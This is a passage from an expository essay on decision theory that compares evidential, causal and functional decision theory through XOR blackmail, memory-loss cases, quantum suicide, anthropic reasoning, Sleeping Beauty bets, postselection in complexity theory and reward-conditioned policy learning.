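Yudkowsky and Soares retell the first letter with smaller sums and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes that exactly one of two things is true: the rumour is false and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't pay. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because the letter isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to.

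Suppose the rumour has a 1% chance of being true. A homeowner who would refuse to pay loses $10,000 on average, while one who would pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. The EDT agent pays because, once she has the letter, she compares a certain loss of $1,000 with a certain loss of $1,000,000.

The predictor needn't be perfect. If she is right 99% of the time, homeowners who get a letter have about a 0.01% chance of termites given that they pay and a 50% chance given that they refuse. Even 51.3% accuracy would be enough, because the payment is so small compared with the damage.

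CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent holds the termites and the letter fixed, so she thinks that if she had paid, the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites and the infallible predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent reasons that a different response would have changed whether she received the letter, but not whether she had termites. This reasoning requires an account of which things vary with the output of a decision procedure, and FDT's supporters haven't fully settled that. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that the theory may be underdefined and proposes building more precise variants.

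### A red light and a dollar

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case in which the agent itself manipulates the signal, without an exotic predictor, and they call it Torture. John's captors have privately tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell with a light that flashes red to indicate tails or green to indicate heads. The light is right 90% of the time.

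Whenever John sees a red light, he can pay $1 to rig it to be red in any later round too. The captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

| | Red in round 1 | Red in round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, John never pays | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Heads, John never pays | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
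| Tails, John pays on red | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.945 |
| Heads, John pays on red | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.145 |

If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If he pays, it is 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145), or about 0.867. Rigging the light adds 0.09 to the chance of red in round 2 whether the coin landed heads or tails. This nearly doubles the chance after heads but raises it by only a tenth after tails, so a red light becomes weaker evidence of tails.

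Under EDT, a drop of 0.033 in the probability of torture is easily worth a dollar. Even if John pays in both rounds, the payments are worthwhile by this measure as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. Under CDT, he should keep the dollar because he can't change how the coin landed. The same is true under FDT, since his decision procedure doesn't influence the coin either.

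The payment looks attractive to John because of his memory loss. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer who uses a biotech company's warning service. The company warns her the day before each attack and, for an extra fee, will also send random false alarms. EDT doesn't recommend buying future false alarms, because they won't reduce the number of migraines. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn she had bought them in the past. John can't remember whether he paid earlier, so paying now gives him evidence that he did. For readers who think memory loss is a failure of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein replace the earlier John with a twin who is sure to make the same choices.

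### Knowing one's own mind

The best-known defence of EDT is Ellery Eells's "tickle" defence, from the early 1980s. In the ice cream example, the gene presumably affects the choice by causing a craving. A person who notices the craving already has the bad news. Choosing that flavour gives her no further evidence about her genes, so under EDT she can eat the flavour she likes.

This defence doesn't help the homeowner. The letter is about what she will do, so given the letter, refusing implies termites however well she understands her own desires. She would have a reason to refuse if she knew the predictor had expected her to pay, because the prediction and the letter together would mean her house was sound. But with such a reliable predictor, knowing the prediction amounts to knowing her own choice before she makes it. The defence also fails for John, because his evidence comes from what he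 actually chooses when he sees red, and no feeling beforehand can replace it.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, suggested also requiring that an agent choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. This requirement separates deciding on an act from performing it, since an accident might prevent the agent from carrying it out.

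The ratifiability requirement would probably stop John from paying. If he has decided to pay on red, his credence in torture is about 0.867 whether or not he manages to hand over the dollar this time, so he would do better to keep it. Refusing meets the requirement, because if he has decided to refuse, he also does better by keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they distrust the requirement because it sometimes forbids every option.

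*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a similar instability in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can also bet that the prediction was wrong. If the predictor expected two boxes, an agent who makes this bet gains $75 by taking one box and loses $25 by taking two. An agent who expects that prediction therefore prefers one box. But as she leans towards one box, she starts to think the predictor expected that, and then two boxes look better. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, had discussed the choice as though the agent's initial belief stayed fixed. The 2026 paper objects that this initial belief shouldn't determine the choice if people deliberate before they act.

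Requiring ratifiability doesn't stop the homeowner from paying, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Their predictor foresees the act itself, including any slip. Even if she has decided to pay, failing to do so at the last minute would mean that she had termites, so paying is ratifiable and refusing is not. If the predictor foresaw only decisions, a homeowner who had decided to pay would know that her house was sound and could keep her $1,000.

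### What counts as an ostrich

In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) defends judging decisions by what they reveal rather than what they cause. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he notes that "ostrich-like" has several meanings, some of which apply to every standard decision theory and some of which don't apply even to EDT. He prefers to reserve the term for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic.

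EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because the agent evaluates it with her current beliefs, and on those beliefs termites or torture are no less likely given that she takes it. So neither the homeowner nor John is an ostrich on Ahmed's definition. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't insist on the word "ostrich". They object that John pays for something whose only value is as news, and a narrower definition doesn't address that objection.

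In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow looks for a middle position. An act can be evidence that the world is good in ways the agent can't control, or evidence that the act itself is in a position to do good. Gallow's revised causal theory counts only the second kind. Paying the predictor or rigging the light provides only the first kind of evidence, so an agent who follows the theory would do neither.

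John has another possible defence if he accepts what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, as some philosophers do. It holds that information about where or when one is shouldn't affect one's beliefs about what the world as a whole is like. On this view, when John sees a red light, he learns only that he sees red at least once. The probability of that is 0.59 whether or not he pays on red, and the probability that he sees red at least once and the coin landed tails is 0.495 either way. His credence in torture is therefore about 0.84 under both policies, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

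Most philosophers who work on such beliefs reject the thesis, partly because of what it implies when the example changes slightly. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red and each red flash with green, red, red. John is then certain to see both colours, so the thesis implies that no flash gives him any evidence about the coin.

Isaacs and Levinstein also avoid the issue by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John never has the same experience twice, so when he sees, say, a dim red light, he learns something about the world as a whole. Even supporters of the thesis then get 0.9 and 0.867. The thesis doesn't affect the termite letter case, since the homeowner knows where and when she is.

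### Who ends up better off

EDT's supporters often point out that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem tend to leave with more money than two-boxers, and ask two-boxers "why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) explains why two-boxers can't make the same argument against EDT using a predictor who rewards people for going against it. Once she convincingly announces the reward, EDT recommends the choice she rewards.

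The letter and the light avoid this, but only if one counts the right cases. Among homeowners who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so an evidentialist can still ask her question. Some online defenders of EDT do, arguing that only these homeowners matter because the problem stipulates a letter. But among all the homeowners who hear the rumour, those disposed to pay have termites just as often as the others and lose $990 more on average.

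John's case has the same ambiguity. His captors torture him half the time whatever his policy. But he sees an average of 1.09 red lights if he pays on red and 1 if he doesn't, so paying means less torture per red light. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the argument from results counts against EDT here. An evidentialist who judged policies by torture per red light would be using a measure that John can improve just by producing more red lights.

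Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander judges a decision theory by imagining an intervention that enforces it on a whole population, as education or policy might. By this measure, a population of EDT agents has as many infested houses as any other population and also pays $1,000 for every sound house. Sjölander recommends a new theory, in which agents maximise a model of their own counterfactual utility, and shows that it is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. The paper mentions XOR blackmail but works through the smoking lesion (a medical version of the ice cream case) and Newcomb's problem.

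Some causalists also put little weight on results. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, constructs a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but adds that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases where each does better on average. Torture is harder to dismiss as one more contrived case, because John's payment gets him only a different reading of a lamp, which is worth nothing even by his own standards.

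### Blocking the letter

Another reply is that although an EDT agent would pay, no one could easily exploit it. If the agent knew about the scheme in advance, it would send the researcher's messages to spam. In the stock-market case, an agent that knew it would pay would spend up to $99.6 million on such a filter, which is the difference between the two average losses.

This protects an agent that sees the letter coming, but it is odd behavior, since the same agent would hand over $100 million if the filter failed. It also works only if the agent can predict whether it would pay. Suppose the homeowner thinks there is only a 50% chance that she would pay, and the predictor knows which she will do. A letter then arrives half the time. If she plans to pay, she takes every letter to mean a sound house and a loss of $1,000. Without a letter, the chance of termites is still 1%, for an average loss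 of $10,000. She expects to lose $5,500 if she lets the letter through and $10,000 if she blocks it, so she doesn't block it.

EDT agents avoid information in other situations too. In Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent pays, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents, and it expects the predictor to have foreseen that. Paying at least stops the agent from making a later choice that it now regards as bad, whereas none of John's later decisions depends on the light.

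### One action or a whole policy

The filter raises the question of how an EDT agent should plan over several steps. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that there are two natural answers. At each step, the agent takes an action and then makes an observation. It can predict the observation from either of these:

- Pr(next observation | history, next action)
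- Pr(next observation | history, next action, later actions follow the policy)

The first gives action-evidential decision theory and the second gives policy-evidential decision theory. The two agree when only one decision remains, so an agent following either theory pays the predictor once the letter has arrived. Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT doesn't split into separate action and policy versions. Intervening on a later action gives no evidence about an earlier observation, so it makes no difference whether the agent intervenes on one action or all of them.

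In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or skip the doctor and perhaps come across a kitten. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people have the parasite, and that infected people, who seek out cats, are more likely to meet a kitten and to pet it.

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Meets no kitten | 10 | 40 |
| Meets a kitten and leaves it alone | 8 | 8 |
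| Meets a kitten and pets it | 32 | 2 |

The illness has a utility of −10, petting a kitten has a utility of 1, and seeing the doctor has a utility of −3. An agent following either version of EDT would not pet a kitten, because 32 out of 34 of those who pet one are infected, compared with half of those who don't.

An action-evidential agent expects to meet a kitten half the time. Without treatment, it expects to lose 5 on average if it meets one and leaves it alone, and 2 if it meets none, because 10 of the 50 people who meet no kitten are infected. The average is 3.5, so it goes to the doctor. A policy-evidential agent treats its plan never to pet a kitten as evidence from the start, so it ignores the 34 people who pet one. Only 18 of the other 66 are infected, so it expects to lose about 2.7 without treatment and skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues describe the same difference between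 the two agents. A CDT agent would pet the kitten. It expects to lose 4.5 on average without treatment, so it goes to the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent's plan also changes its forecast of a chance event. The chance of meeting a kitten is 50%, but only 16 of the 66 people whose behaviour fits the plan met one, or about 24%. Everitt and colleagues ask whether such an agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained.

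This would bring back the lottery exploit without a device. Suppose the agent's model of itself assigns some action a probability of one in 10,000, and the agent plans to take that action if it loses and behave as usual if it wins. Nearly all the losing cases then conflict with the plan, so conditioning on the plan raises the probability of a win from 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or about 99%. The fair lottery then scores about 98.

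Everitt and colleagues answer that most such plans fail because the agent must choose a policy it will still want to follow at every later step. After a loss, the strange action usually isn't the best one available, so the agent wouldn't carry it out and can't plan on it. Arranging for a friend to pay it a penny for standing on its head after a loss wouldn't help if its model of itself were accurate, because it would then expect to stand on its head, and the plan would no longer rule out the losing cases.

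## Conditioning on one's own survival or existence

An agent who counts only the futures in which she is alive has a conditional objective with her own survival as the condition. For her, a device that kills her if her ticket loses raises the value of the fair lottery from 0 to 99. Unlike an agent that plans to stand on its head after a loss, she can't change her mind once she has lost.

Philosophers and physicists have argued about this kind of reasoning mainly in connection with quantum mechanics. Related puzzles concern existence rather than survival, such as what people can infer from being among the first humans or one of many copies.

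### Quantum suicide

Ignoring one's own death normally looks like wishful thinking, because a player who loses is dead and collects nothing. It becomes more tempting under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens on its own branch of reality, with a weight that acts as a probability. If a quantum measurement decides the fair lottery, the player wins and lives on branches with a total weight of 1%, and loses and dies on the others. Some version of her therefore always survives to collect the prize.

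This thought experiment is usually called quantum suicide. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* lists the physicist Max Tegmark among those who think the player should expect to survive, and the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace among those who don't.

David Lewis sided with the first group in a 2001 lecture, arguing that nobody should expect the experience of being dead, because there is no such experience. He had believed this since about 1960, according to a letter quoted in the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*: "One surviving branch is good enough. Who needs two?"

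The death has to be immediate. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post about the lecture, points out that if someone sees the bullet coming on a branch where she dies, that branch still contains an experience for her to anticipate.

Lewis didn't think his conclusion was good news, because most dangers can also injure people without killing them, and the injured survivors count. In a passage quoted in *Many worlds* (von Fintel, 2011), he predicts a decline that always stops just before death. In the lottery, for example, suppose the device fails after one loss in a hundred and leaves the player with injuries worth −1,000. The average over her surviving futures is then (0.01 × 99 − 0.0099 × 1,000) / 0.0199, or about −448.

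### Which futures to count

Another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, had used a similar argument in 2000 against a version of the many-worlds view. In his example, someone who may punish you for refusing invites you to spend an hour in a box that has a 50% chance of filling with poison. If only your living successors matter, you should get in, because all of them will be unharmed.

Papineau replies in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* that the argument depends on an optional premise. One can weigh only the outcomes that one's successors experience, or all outcomes, including those one does not survive. Suppose leaving the box unharmed is worth 0, refusing to get in is worth −10 on average and death is worth −1,000. Under the first rule, getting in is worth 0, which is better than refusing. Under the second, it is worth −500, which is worse than refusing, just as it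 would be if there were only one world.

Papineau considers three reasons for preferring the first rule:

- Perhaps only experiences have value. But people can reasonably care about a garden that will outlive them, and death is still worse than a good life even if it contains no suffering. The argument would also recommend the box to people who don't believe in many worlds.
- Perhaps the chance of survival is 100%. That is right for the survivor afterwards, but when you decide whether to get in, it is still 50%.
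- Perhaps a branch can't exist without a mind to experience it. Then there would be no fatal branch to fear, but most versions of the theory don't make branches depend on minds.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* answers the second point by saying that many worlds has no objective chances, only weights, and that people disagree about how to turn weights into expectations. "What will happen?" is a separate question from "Where will I find myself?", which is only about branches that contain a survivor. On this view, the dispute is about what a person should value, which physics can't settle.

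That makes the conditional question legitimate, but it doesn't show that anyone should use the answer to decide whether to switch on the device. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) argues that deaths on other branches don't increase the weight of the surviving ones. Winners have a weight of 1% and get 99 with or without the device. Its only effect is to kill the losers, who would otherwise have lived with a loss of 1.

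Philosophers also disagree about whether surviving is evidence for many worlds. Lewis wrote that people who found themselves alive after wandering about a busy road around closing time would have excellent evidence for it. Suppose someone gives many worlds a probability of 50% and then survives a 1% chance. If the evidence is that somebody survived, which many worlds guarantees, the probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 99%. Papineau argued in a later paper that if the evidence is that she herself survived, it was equally unlikely on either theory, so the probability stays at 50%. *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* (2026) also uses the original weight as the likelihood of survival, and treats the rescaled figure of 100% as only a conditional probability.

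*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that Papineau's reply has unwelcome implications. The same reasoning would rule out using the existence of many universes to explain why the constants of physics permit life, since the evidence would be that this particular universe permits it. The reply also seems to require a fact about which survivor is "me" beyond psychological continuity, and many supporters of the many-worlds interpretation reject such facts.

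### Adam's deer

A person can also tie the number of people who will ever exist to a chance event. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people so far and know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, an event that normally has a probability of one in 10,000.

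What they should then expect depends on how they reason about their place among all observers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were chosen at random from a "reference class" of observers, which here includes everyone who ever exists. Bostrom supports it with a thought experiment about a dungeon of 100 prisoners, 90 of them in cells painted blue on the outside. A prisoner who can't see the outside of their cell should be 90% confident that it is blue, and if all the prisoners bet that way, 90 of them win.

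The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that one's existence is evidence that many observers exist, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. Suppose having a child would lead to a total of 2 billion people.

| | Deer comes, no child | No deer, many descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| People who ever live | 2 | 2 billion |
| Chance that a random person is one of the first two | 1 | 1 in a billion |
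| Probability under SSA | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| Probability under SSA with SIA | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Under SSA, Adam multiplies the first row by the third. This gives the deer's arrival a weight of 0.0001 and its absence a weight of about 0.000000001, so he is almost certain that the deer will come. Under SIA, he also multiplies by the second row. The larger population makes Adam more likely to exist and less likely to be first, by exactly the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the deer remains as improbable as before.

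The condition is "I am one of the first two people". It holds for everyone if the deer comes and for only one person in a billion if it doesn't. Adam could do the same with the fair lottery by planning to have descendants only if he loses. Under SSA, the losing case would then keep only a billionth of its weight, and the ticket would be worth almost exactly 99.

The event can even be in the past. In Bostrom's example, Adam has already shuffled a deck, and Eve chooses the top card by resolving to have a child unless that card is the queen of spades. In Wolfgang Schwarz's example, a device will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure humanity's survival for millions of years if it is odd. Under SSA, people alive now should be nearly certain that the digit is even.

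### Whether the plan has any influence

Bostrom denies that SSA implies Adam has magical powers, though Adam seems to have them. Adam's resolution indicates that the deer will come but doesn't cause it to. An observer outside the reference class would still put the probability at one in 10,000. Bostrom argues that if Adam had tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would have come, because the possible world most like ours is one where deer ignore people's intentions. Adam's expectation that a deer would come would have been rational but mistaken.

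Adam can't use our argument to correct himself, because he doesn't know that we will exist. If he did, he would know that he has descendants and therefore that his plan fails.

Bostrom adds that any rule for uncertain reasoning misleads people in unusual positions, and that being one of the first two humans is very unusual. This defends SSA as a rule for the average observer. But only Adam and Eve ever have to decide about the deer, so the fact that SSA works well for billions of other people doesn't make the plan a good one.

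Bostrom's next example is a plan people might really attempt. In 2100 a world government called UN++ faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves to respond to each burst that occurs by settling enough of space to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some factor. With a factor of 1,000, the probability of each burst under SSA falls to 0.0009 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 0.9%. The chance of escaping ten bursts in a row rises from one in ten billion to about 91%.

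Under EDT, UN++ should adopt the plan if the bursts are bad enough, because adopting it is evidence that they won't happen. Under CDT, it shouldn't, since colonies can't stop a burst. Bostrom notes that on some theories a long enough run of coincidences would count as causation, in which case UN++ would have reason to adopt the plan if and only if it expected to adopt it.

SSA also implies that we should never expect to reach this position. Either the bursts would have to fail one after another, or we would have to be among the very first of an enormous number of people. Bostrom still finds the results deeply counterintuitive and suggests that a narrower reference class might avoid them.

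SIA avoids them too. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* recommends treating possible observers like actual ones for the related reason that doing so cancels an argument that humanity will probably die out soon. Bostrom objects with the example of a "presumptuous philosopher" who hears of two equally plausible theories of physics, one with a trillion times as many observers as the other. Using SIA, the philosopher concludes that the larger theory is a trillion times more likely and tells the physicists that their experiment is unnecessary.

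### Copies made after a win

Yudkowsky described a version of the exploit for SIA in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). A person who runs as a computer program buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and goes to sleep. If she wins, the computer wakes a trillion copies of her for ten seconds, long enough to see the result, and then merges them into one. If she loses, it wakes her as usual.

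If every copy counts equally, winning gets a weight of 0.000000001 × 1 trillion = 1,000 and losing gets a weight of about 1, so she should be 99.9% sure that she will open her eyes and see that she has won. With the fair lottery, making 1,000 copies after a win would raise the ticket's value to about 90. A device that misses one loss in a thousand would do the same, because removing losers affects the average in the same way as adding winners.

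SSA gives the ordinary odds here if nobody else exists, because it doesn't give a world extra weight for having more observers. Each assumption therefore blocks one plan but not the other.

| Event that the plan should make likely | SSA | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| A deer comes past Adam's cave | 99.999% | 0.01% |
| The program wakes to a win | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

*The Anthropic Trilemma* argues that, without any copying, a person can't guarantee a win by declaring that only winners count as them, because they still wake up the next day looking at the losing numbers. Yudkowsky suspects that people can't simply choose what to expect, and notes that quantum mechanics seems to fix how much of a person goes down each branch.

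*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* tests the copying plan by asking what trades the author would accept. With a one-in-a-million lottery and a trillion copies, the author wouldn't give up a chocolate bar now so that one of the winning copies could have two, and concludes that the plan gives no reason to anticipate winning. The test depends on how one values copies. Someone who added up every copy's pleasure might give up a lot for them all to have chocolate, because a win would bring a trillion bars' worth of pleasure, even though copying wouldn't make a win more likely.

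### Bets with Sleeping Beauty

These plans require strange beliefs about one's place in the world. But the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes a betting argument from beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, and he blames EDT for the bettor's loss.

It adapts the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory in between. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think 1/3. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of bets that a halfer accepts one by one, although together they lose her 5 however the coin lands. Others pointed out that a halfer who follows EDT avoids this loss. She treats accepting a bet now as evidence that she accepts it at every waking, so she counts the loss after tails twice and refuses. Rachael Briggs then proved that halfers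 who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both safe from such sets of bets, assuming that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this assumption. Beauty always wakes twice. On Monday her room is white or black, depending on one fair coin. On Tuesday a second coin decides whether her room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. A bookmaker offers two bets:

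- before the experiment, a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin says "grey";
- whenever she wakes in a white or black room, a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin says "opposite".

| | Second coin says "grey" | Second coin says "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 22 | −20 |
| Second bet | −24 (offered once) | 9 + 9 (offered twice) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the first bet, which gains 1 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three equally likely possibilities remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. The probability that the second coin landed "opposite" is therefore 2/3. Under CDT, the second bet has an expected return of 2/3 × 33 = 22 for a price of 24, so she refuses. Under EDT, accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one, since the two situations are symmetrical. She expects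 to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. She also accepts in a black room for the same reason, and so loses 2 overall for certain.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. When Beauty is in the white room, she counts her bets in black rooms only in the cases where she also sees a white one. This excludes the case where she sees black and then grey, which is the only one in which betting in a black room loses money. Averaged over all four cases, always accepting the second bet yields (2 × 18 − 2 × 24) / 4 = −3. A Beauty who settled her policy before the experiment would therefore take the first bet and refuse the second.

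Conitzer considers several ways to avoid this result. Beauty could deny that her choice in a white room says anything about her choice in a black one, but that is hard to believe unless colour affects how she decides. Similarly, if we saw someone being kind to a person on her left, we would expect her to be kind to people on her right. The bookmaker also doesn't exploit secret information, since he could sleep and forget along with Beauty, and she could know his whole strategy in advance.

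Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes in the white room and the other in the black room. Each treats her choice as evidence about her twin's, and together they lose 2. Conitzer admits that a sure loss by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss by one, although the twins want exactly the same thing.

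A supporter of EDT could also keep the theory for cases where an act is evidence about the environment, such as a predictor's forecast, and abandon it where an act is evidence about similar decisions. Conitzer doubts that anyone can draw this distinction coherently. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers against Hitchcock's bets in the original problem, partly by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for it. A Beauty who turned to EDT for that reason would still face Conitzer's bets.

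### Guessing an answer and discarding the failures

Computer scientists have measured how much an agent could achieve if it could ignore its failures, an ability they call postselection. A postselecting algorithm makes random choices and produces two bits. One marks whether the run counts, and the other gives a yes-or-no answer. The algorithm solves a problem if at least two-thirds of the runs that count give the right answer. Nearly all runs can be discarded, as long as some count. *Computational Complexity of Some Quantum Theories in 1+1 Dimensions* (2015) compares this to having free retries.

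BPP_path, also called PostBPP, is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size. It includes every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, Scott Aaronson's doctoral thesis, describes how to solve NP problems by guessing a solution and postselecting on its being right.

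Suppose a puzzle has 100 yes-or-no choices and we want to know whether it has a solution. The algorithm guesses all 100 at random. If the guess works, it keeps the run and answers "yes". If not, it nearly always discards the run, but with probability 1 in 2^110 it keeps the run and answers "no". If there is exactly one solution, a kept "yes" is about 1,024 times as likely as a kept "no". If there is none, every kept run answers "no". Without those rare exceptions, a puzzle with no solution would leave no runs to average over, which would mean dividing by zero, as in the shutdown schemes.

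The name BPP_path comes from an equivalent definition that counts every path of the computation equally, however many coin tosses it contains. An algorithm can then carry out a version of Yudkowsky's copying plan by tossing 110 extra coins after a correct guess, which turns one successful path into 2^110.

Quantum computers gain even more from postselection. Aaronson proves in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2005) that PostBQP, the quantum counterpart of BPP_path, equals PP. PP contains the problems for which some fast randomised algorithm answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct, and less than half the time otherwise. The probability of a "yes" can be so close to one half that no feasible number of runs would reveal the difference. One problem in PP is deciding whether at least half of the 2^n possible settings of n switches turn on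 a lamp.

To solve this with postselection, a quantum computer puts all the settings into superposition and computes the lamp's state for each. If s settings turn the lamp on, postselecting on the right measurement leaves a quantum bit with amplitudes in the ratio 2^n − s to s. A second postselection yields a bit with one amplitude proportional to s and the other to 2^n − 2s. The second amplitude is positive only if fewer than half the settings turn the lamp on. It may be tiny, but the computer can try different scalings until the two amplitudes are similar in size, and then a measurement can detect the sign. Ordinary probabilities are never negative, so the classical algorithm has no sign to detect.

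This does not help anyone who is affected by the discarded runs. If the 100-choice puzzle has one solution, a random guess has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct. A machine making a billion guesses per second would need about 40 trillion years on average to find the solution.

*Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (2026) describes avoiding the long wait for a hard puzzle's solution by guessing one and killing every observer if the guess is wrong. The survivors would all agree that hard puzzles are easy, but the method only replaces computing time with deaths. The killing doesn't help the survivors either, because the branches where the guess was right would have the same weight and contain the same solution if nobody died in the others.

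The theorem is still useful for questions that don't involve postselection. In the 1970s John Gill asked whether, given any two problems in PP, the question "Is the answer to both of them yes?" is also in PP. Mathematicians eventually proved that it is, with some difficulty. For PostBQP the proof is almost trivial. A combined algorithm repeats each of the two algorithms enough to make errors rare, keeps only the runs where both postselections succeed, and answers "yes" if both algorithms do. Since PostBQP equals PP, the same holds for PP.

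## Policies trained to act as if success were given

Designers often collect records of past attempts, discard the failed ones, and train a policy to take the actions that accompanied high scores. If luck produced some of those scores, the policy learns to repeat gambles that usually fail.

The condition in this case is a high score. Lucky runs tend to have high scores, so selecting the records by score produces the same covariance that the lottery agent had to arrange. No agent here builds a device or tries to influence whether the condition holds.

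### What a request for a high score selects

Suppose that half of the recorded attempts took a safe action worth 5. The other half took a gamble that pays 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. A policy that copies the actions behind a given score follows Bayes' rule:

P(action | score) = P(action) × P(score | action) / P(score)

The first factor is how often past attempts took the action, and the second is how often the action led to that score. The safe action never led to 10, so a policy asked for 10 gambles every time.

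| Request | Chance that the policy gambles | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 100% | 1 |
| At least 5 | 9% | 4.6 |
| Exactly 5 | 0% | 5 |

The gamble's losses make a score of 10 rarer in the records, but this doesn't change the first row because no other action produces that score. The size of the losses doesn't matter either. If each loss scored −1,000, a request for 10 would produce the same policy, which would average −899. Collecting more records wouldn't help, since the formula already assumes exact probabilities.

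### Inference that changes the luck

The same error appears when researchers treat reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a reward, as a problem of inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches to each time step a variable that marks the step as "optimal" with probability e^r, where r is the reward. (This requires negative rewards, but subtracting a constant from all of them changes nothing.) One then supposes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent took. The inferred probability of a whole sequence of events is proportional to

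ordinary probability of the sequence × e^(total reward)

In a deterministic environment, this supposition favours actions that lead to high rewards. In a random one, it also changes the probabilities of chance events. In the example, the gamble's chance of winning rises from 10% to 99.96% once we suppose that the outcome was optimal. The gamble's inferred value is log(0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 × e^0), or about 7.7, which is more than the safe action's 5.

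Levine explains that the calculation treats the agent as if it had some control over the environment's dynamics. An agent with such control would sensibly remove the bad outcomes of its risky actions. The lottery agent needs a device to remove bad outcomes from its score, whereas here the inference removes them automatically.

The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values while fitting the policy. The agent then maximises its average reward plus a bonus for varied actions, and the gamble is worth its true average of 1. As with an intervention on the shutdown button, supposing success no longer changes the probabilities assigned to the draw.

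| | Luck inferred along with the actions | Luck held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the safe action | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the gamble | 7.7 | 1 |
| Chance that the policy gambles | 94% | 2% |
| Average score | 1.3 | 4.9 |

The uncorrected form is still in use. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) builds on Diffuser, a planner that generates a whole sequence of states and actions at once and multiplies its probability by the exponential of a predicted return. Because the sequence includes states, this also makes lucky states more likely in a random environment.

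### Sequence models in random environments

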